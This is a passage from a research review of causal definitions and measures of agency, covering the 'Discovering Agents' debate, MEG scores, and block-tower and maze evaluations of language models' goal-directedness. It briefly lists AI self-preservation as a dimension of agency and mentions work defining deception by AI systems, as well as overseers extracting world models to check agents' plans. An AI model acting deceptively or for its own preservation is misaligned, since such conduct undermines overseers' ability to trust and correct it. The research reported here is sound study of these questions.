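Carey's main objection was that the definition works only after someone has sorted the variables into object-level and mechanism variables. To do this for a physical system, an analyst has to decide what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representations of what the action will achieve. For example, the analyst might have to decide how accurate an ant's beliefs about a coming battle must be before we say that it fights to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the paper showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it.

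The sorting is easy to get wrong. Eric Langlois and Everitt had earlier modelled a learning system whose actions a human can override. They drew the policy as an event within the run and added an arrow from the override to the policy, which could suggest that the system sees the override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues redrew the graph so that the policy depends on how the human tends to intervene, but no single decision depends on what the human is about to do.

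Everitt accepted that the method relies on this division, and replied that the paper should have made more of the two-round slot-machine example in Appendix B. The choices and payouts in each round are object-level variables, and the rules that determine them are mechanisms. After merging the rounds, an experimenter changes the payout rule in both and measures the policy in the second, when the program has had a chance to learn. This is a good answer for systems that repeat the same task. It's less helpful for an ant, whose life doesn't divide neatly into rounds, and it leaves open Carey's question about representations.

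Leventov doubted that some mechanisms exist outside the modeller's head, because a mechanism that nobody can intervene on, and that people know only through the events it supposedly produces, could be anything. Leventov would treat such a mechanism as a belief and draw the arrow from the events to the belief, since the mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it. This seems mistaken for the ice, because an experimenter can spread grit whatever the mouse believes. The criticism is stronger for something like a person's preferences, which nobody can reset at will. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables and mechanisms they know how to measure and change, and Leventov thought this advice conflicted with much of the paper.

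Even with the sorting settled, someone has to choose which variables to include. In the thermometer example, adding or removing the blueprint changes which variable counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues argue that these results don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the two models. It is the process that turns a blueprint into a thermometer when the model includes the blueprint, and the distribution of thermometers that get made when it doesn't.

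The critic who raised the language-model case gave a harder example, Minecraft modelled as a grid with one variable for the contents of each location. No location is an agent, because the players move around. The modeller would need more abstract variables, such as "what this player does next", and the algorithms don't supply them. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post that explains earlier work on causal abstraction, offers a test for such variables. A high-level variable is good if its effects are the same however we set it at the lower level. For example, "the mouse is on the right" is a good variable if the mouse's chance of finding cheese doesn't depend on where on the right it stands. The test can rule out bad variables, but several sets might pass.

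In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), including "Discovering Agents" co-author Jonathan Richens, treat the dependence on variables as a general fact about agency. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that we can judge each of these only relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices the observer has already made. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having 20° as its goal. A network that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change in the rule counts. The disagreement over the network that sees the cheese is also about which kind of change counts.

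Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues for the source of action, and claim that one plausible choice of variables may reveal an agent where another reveals none. The thermostat example shows this, since the thermostat becomes part of an agent when the model includes its designers. The thermometer example doesn't, because all three versions contain an agent and only the labels move. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Once two analysts agree on the variables and on how to intervene on them, experiments can settle whether the model contains an agent, and a model that leaves out the consequences of an action is a poor one for finding out whether those consequences matter. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a principle for choosing between them to future work.

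Kenton was more optimistic in the forum comments, expecting that merging variables into coarser ones would usually preserve whether a model contains any agent, though not how many agents it contains or which variables are decisions and utilities. This was a guess unsupported by results, and "Discovering Agents" warns that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms discover agents.

### Can anyone run the experiments?

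The commenter Algon asked how demanding the method is, having found a few years earlier that working out a causal graph for an agent and its environment was difficult. Kenton replied with the O(N²) estimate for N variables and suggested using fewer, coarser variables if that was too demanding.

Everitt replied more radically that the main value of the work is "conceptual clarification" and that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. A reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to causal experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that the wording was slightly too strong. For Everitt, it matters that an experiment could in principle detect an agent, because this gives the concept a definite meaning. But Everitt did not claim to have an algorithm that could list all the agents in an environment, and did not expect anyone to automate causal inference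 soon. On this view, causal influence diagrams are useful because they force people to state the assumptions behind informal arguments.

The worked examples support Everitt's view. Kenton and colleagues corrected the recommender and actor-critic diagrams by reasoning about what the experiments would find, without running any. The corrections are still useful because they reveal an assumption about training data in one case and a missing agent in the other, but they don't show that anyone could find an unknown agent in an unfamiliar system.

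The 2022 abstract announced the first causal discovery algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data", although the paper's conclusion added that the process works in principle and under some assumptions. The journal abstract adds the caveat about variables and assumptions, and refers instead to discovering "the presence of agents", which fits Kenton's guess that the presence of an agent is more robust than the number of agents. With the caveat, Kenton and colleagues concede that somebody has to choose the variables before the algorithms can start. The journal version also states on its second page that discovering an agent is relative to a frame, which the 2022 version said only in its closing discussion and an appendix.

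The critic who raised the three cheese-and-gravity cases largely agreed with Everitt about where the paper's value lies. This critic found the paper very enlightening conceptually, but doubted that causal discovery would work on noisy systems with many variables and thought the proof's assumptions unrealistic. The critic also wanted a measure of how much agency a system has, since Algorithm 2 marks a variable as a decision even if its policy responds only slightly.

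## Research after 2022: measuring goal-directedness and recovering world models

By 2023 the Causal Incentives Working Group was treating agency as a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no question. In a blog post for the group that year, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues described eight dimensions of agency. Four of them are how many options an agent has (degrees of freedom), how much it influences the world, how quickly it adapts, and how well it adapts. The others are how many changes it can cope with in its environment (robustness) and in its goal (retargetability), whether its decisions all serve the same goal (coherence), and whether it tries to keep itself going (self-preservation). A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. AlphaGo, for instance, is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options.

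The four dimensions of adaptation come directly from the 2022 definition. The experimenter still changes a mechanism, but now measures the response instead of only checking whether there is one. Coherence also depends on the definition, because the post identifies a decision's goal by the mechanism changes that the decision adapts to. The post places language models at the highest level of adaptation because people can teach them through the prompt. This supports the forum critic's view that a network with frozen weights can be an agent.

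### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a single number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on Dennett's intentional stance. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log m(D | Pa) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here D is a decision, Pa is the information available when the agent makes it, and k is the number of options. The sum is over all decisions, and E is the average over the situations and choices that π produces. The model policy m is used to predict π. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, we take the most random policy that reaches it, and the maximum is over these policies. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. The result is how much better we predict the behaviour by supposing that the agent aims at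 U, with some degree of competence, than by guessing.

In the main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and walks towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means a more reliable agent. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which gives the two options weights of 2 and ½, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well.

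MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff and the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. Scores can be much higher here because they add up over many decisions. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. They then widened the goal from one square to four and tested the best policy for each width. The score fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Easier goals generally give lower scores because more policies would reach them by accident.

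The researchers also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. That score stayed between 32 and 36 at every width. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explained this better than the real goal did.

Unlike the 2022 test, MEG can rate an agent that often makes mistakes as partly goal-directed, and it doesn't need mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues, like Carey, object that the 2022 test's result depends on which variables someone labels as mechanisms. MEG can be computed on a laptop, at least for small grids.

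But without mechanisms, MEG can't distinguish the mouse from the marble. A marble that always drops to the right scores 0.69 for ringing its bell. MEG also can't separate goals from means, which terminal edges can do. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through another variable, the score for that variable is at least as high as the score for the target. The mouse on ice therefore scores at least as high for reaching a square as for getting cheese. They acknowledge that a score applies only to the conditions in which the behaviour was observed, and suggest that adding interventions might fix this.

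### Testing language models

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might be half-hearted, or it might have poor eyesight. MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate motivation from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

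GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the agent's abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, a model with its measuring skill could average 17 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. It scores 0.75 because it achieved 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random pairs. To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 attempts with errors of that size.

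In spring 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. The models worked with three to five blocks in a text simulation, where each measurement of a block's height was off by about 10%.

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | No full scores, though the best two models came close |
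| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several full scores |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random disruptions | Very high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lower for GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | No full scores, though the best two models came close |

Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one and built a poor tower. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

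A low score doesn't mean a model lacks goals. Developers often train models to be brief and finish quickly, so a model that measures each block only once may be following that training. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its actions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, navigate mazes written as text. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

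In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though it no longer had any use. This comparison comes closest to the 2022 test because removing the door changes what fetching the key achieves. The model mostly passed, but a fixed rule for reading mazes could produce the same pattern.

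Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal roughly where they were. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must have been right by chance, though, since there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good. Changing the activity where the probes read it, one layer at a time, didn't change the model's moves, so it remains unclear whether the model uses this representation.

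### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They begin with counterexamples to MEG, including a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every policy is equally good at getting the cheese, so they conclude that any agent would count as directed towards whatever it can't affect. But MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, because supposing that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict its moves. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese, but this is true only because none of the behaviour is directed towards it.

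Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour might fit all three. CliffWorld has the same problem. The best policy for the four-square goal scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for the one the neural network found, which nobody had set. An experimenter could settle some of these cases by returning to the 2022 approach, which would mean blocking the nearest squares, letting the agent learn, and seeing whether it heads for the others.

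Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats everything except one agent as a passive environment. If two mice are each guessing what the other will do, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes MEG hard to compute in such cases, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Their broader conclusion resembles Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame. Both go too far, because analysts who share a frame will calculate the same score.

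According to Arghal and colleagues, Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its goals if its world model differs from the real environment. Better definitions can't remove this limit, so it matters what the agent's behaviour reveals about its world model.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which keeps choosing well as its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment. They consider a single decision, such as a doctor's diagnosis, that doesn't alter any of the environmental variables the agent's utility depends on. They assume that the best choice depends on what the environment is like. The changes can be any local intervention, which fixes or transforms a variable's value without reference to the other variables, or any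 random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If regret is zero after every such change, then in almost all environments an analyst who knows the utility function can work out the whole causal model from the agent's choices. The model covers every variable that affects utility, including those the agent never observes.

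The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes from one option to another. Suppose a dispenser drops cheese on the left or the right, and a lamp may affect which. A well-informed mouse, which can see neither the lamp nor the cheese, picks a side and has a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese. To find out how often the cheese falls on the right with the lamp on, we turn on the lamp and, with probability 1 − q, also move the cheese to the left by hand. If the true probability is 0.7, the cheese ends up on the right with probability 0.7q. The mouse should go right as long as this exceeds 0.5, so it changes sides when q is about 0.71. Observing only the mouse's choices, we can calculate 0.5 / 0.71 ≈ 0.7. If the same experiment with the lamp off gives 0.6, the lamp affects the cheese and the graph needs an arrow between them.

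An imperfect mouse may switch a little too early or too late. If its regret is never more than δ = 0.05, our estimate could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in each estimated probability stays below a bound that is proportional to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack weak causal links. The two also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

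Richens and Everitt take their notion of an agent from the 2022 definition, but their theorem is about agents that respond well to nearly every change, which is a much stronger requirement. Under the 2022 definition, a mouse that responds only when the cheese moves is an agent, even if it knows little else. The guarantee that the 2022 algorithms find agents also assumed that those agents respond perfectly to any change in the mechanisms. So in the tasks the theorem covers, the agents these algorithms are certain to find seem to have a complete causal model of whatever affects their utility.

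### What reaching many goals reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Their theorem is therefore about retargetability, one of the 2023 dimensions, whereas the earlier theorem is about robustness. In the framework of "Discovering Agents", changing the environment and changing the goal are both changes to mechanisms, since an agent's goal is the mechanism of its utility.

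The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. Its rules don't change, and at least two actions are available. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", sometimes with alternatives. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the policy alone, an analyst can estimate P with an error of at most

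√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

On the icy floor, where the mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.75, and with δ equal to 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.06 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can manage long enough goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails often.

The proof has the agent choose between two goals. Suppose the mouse has to step right from the middle square 100 times, returning after each attempt. It can aim either to keep its footing at most r times or to keep it more than r times. A good planner aims for more than r when r is low and switches to at most r at r = 75, the median number of successes, so the analyst can infer that P is about 0.75. With a less reliable agent, the analyst can only place the switch within a range, which is why the error depends on δ.

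An agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no information about these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers hope that overseers could extract a capable agent's model in this way and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe, though a 20-state environment is far simpler than that use would involve.

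Both theorems show that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses one. They would also hold for a huge lookup table that chose the right actions. The earlier theorem recovers more, because it shows which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent can reach every goal in a fixed environment without knowing this, so the later theorem does not recover it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the later theorem to partially observable environments and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

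### The group's other work and present position

Members of the group have applied the same causal tools to related ideas. *Characterising decision theories with mechanised causal graphs* (2023), by MacDermott, Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, uses the graphs to distinguish rival theories of rational choice. *The reasons that agents act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, gives a causal account of intention and relates it to instrumental goals. *Honesty is the best policy* (2023), also by Ward and colleagues, defines deception by AI systems and proposes ways to reduce it.

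In 2025, much of this research took place at Google DeepMind. Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, who wrote the second world-model paper, all worked there, as did four of the language-model evaluation's seven authors. The other three were at the University of Chicago and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. The 2026 work is more spread out. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond extended the mechanised graphs to collective agents, and none of the maze study's nine authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation.
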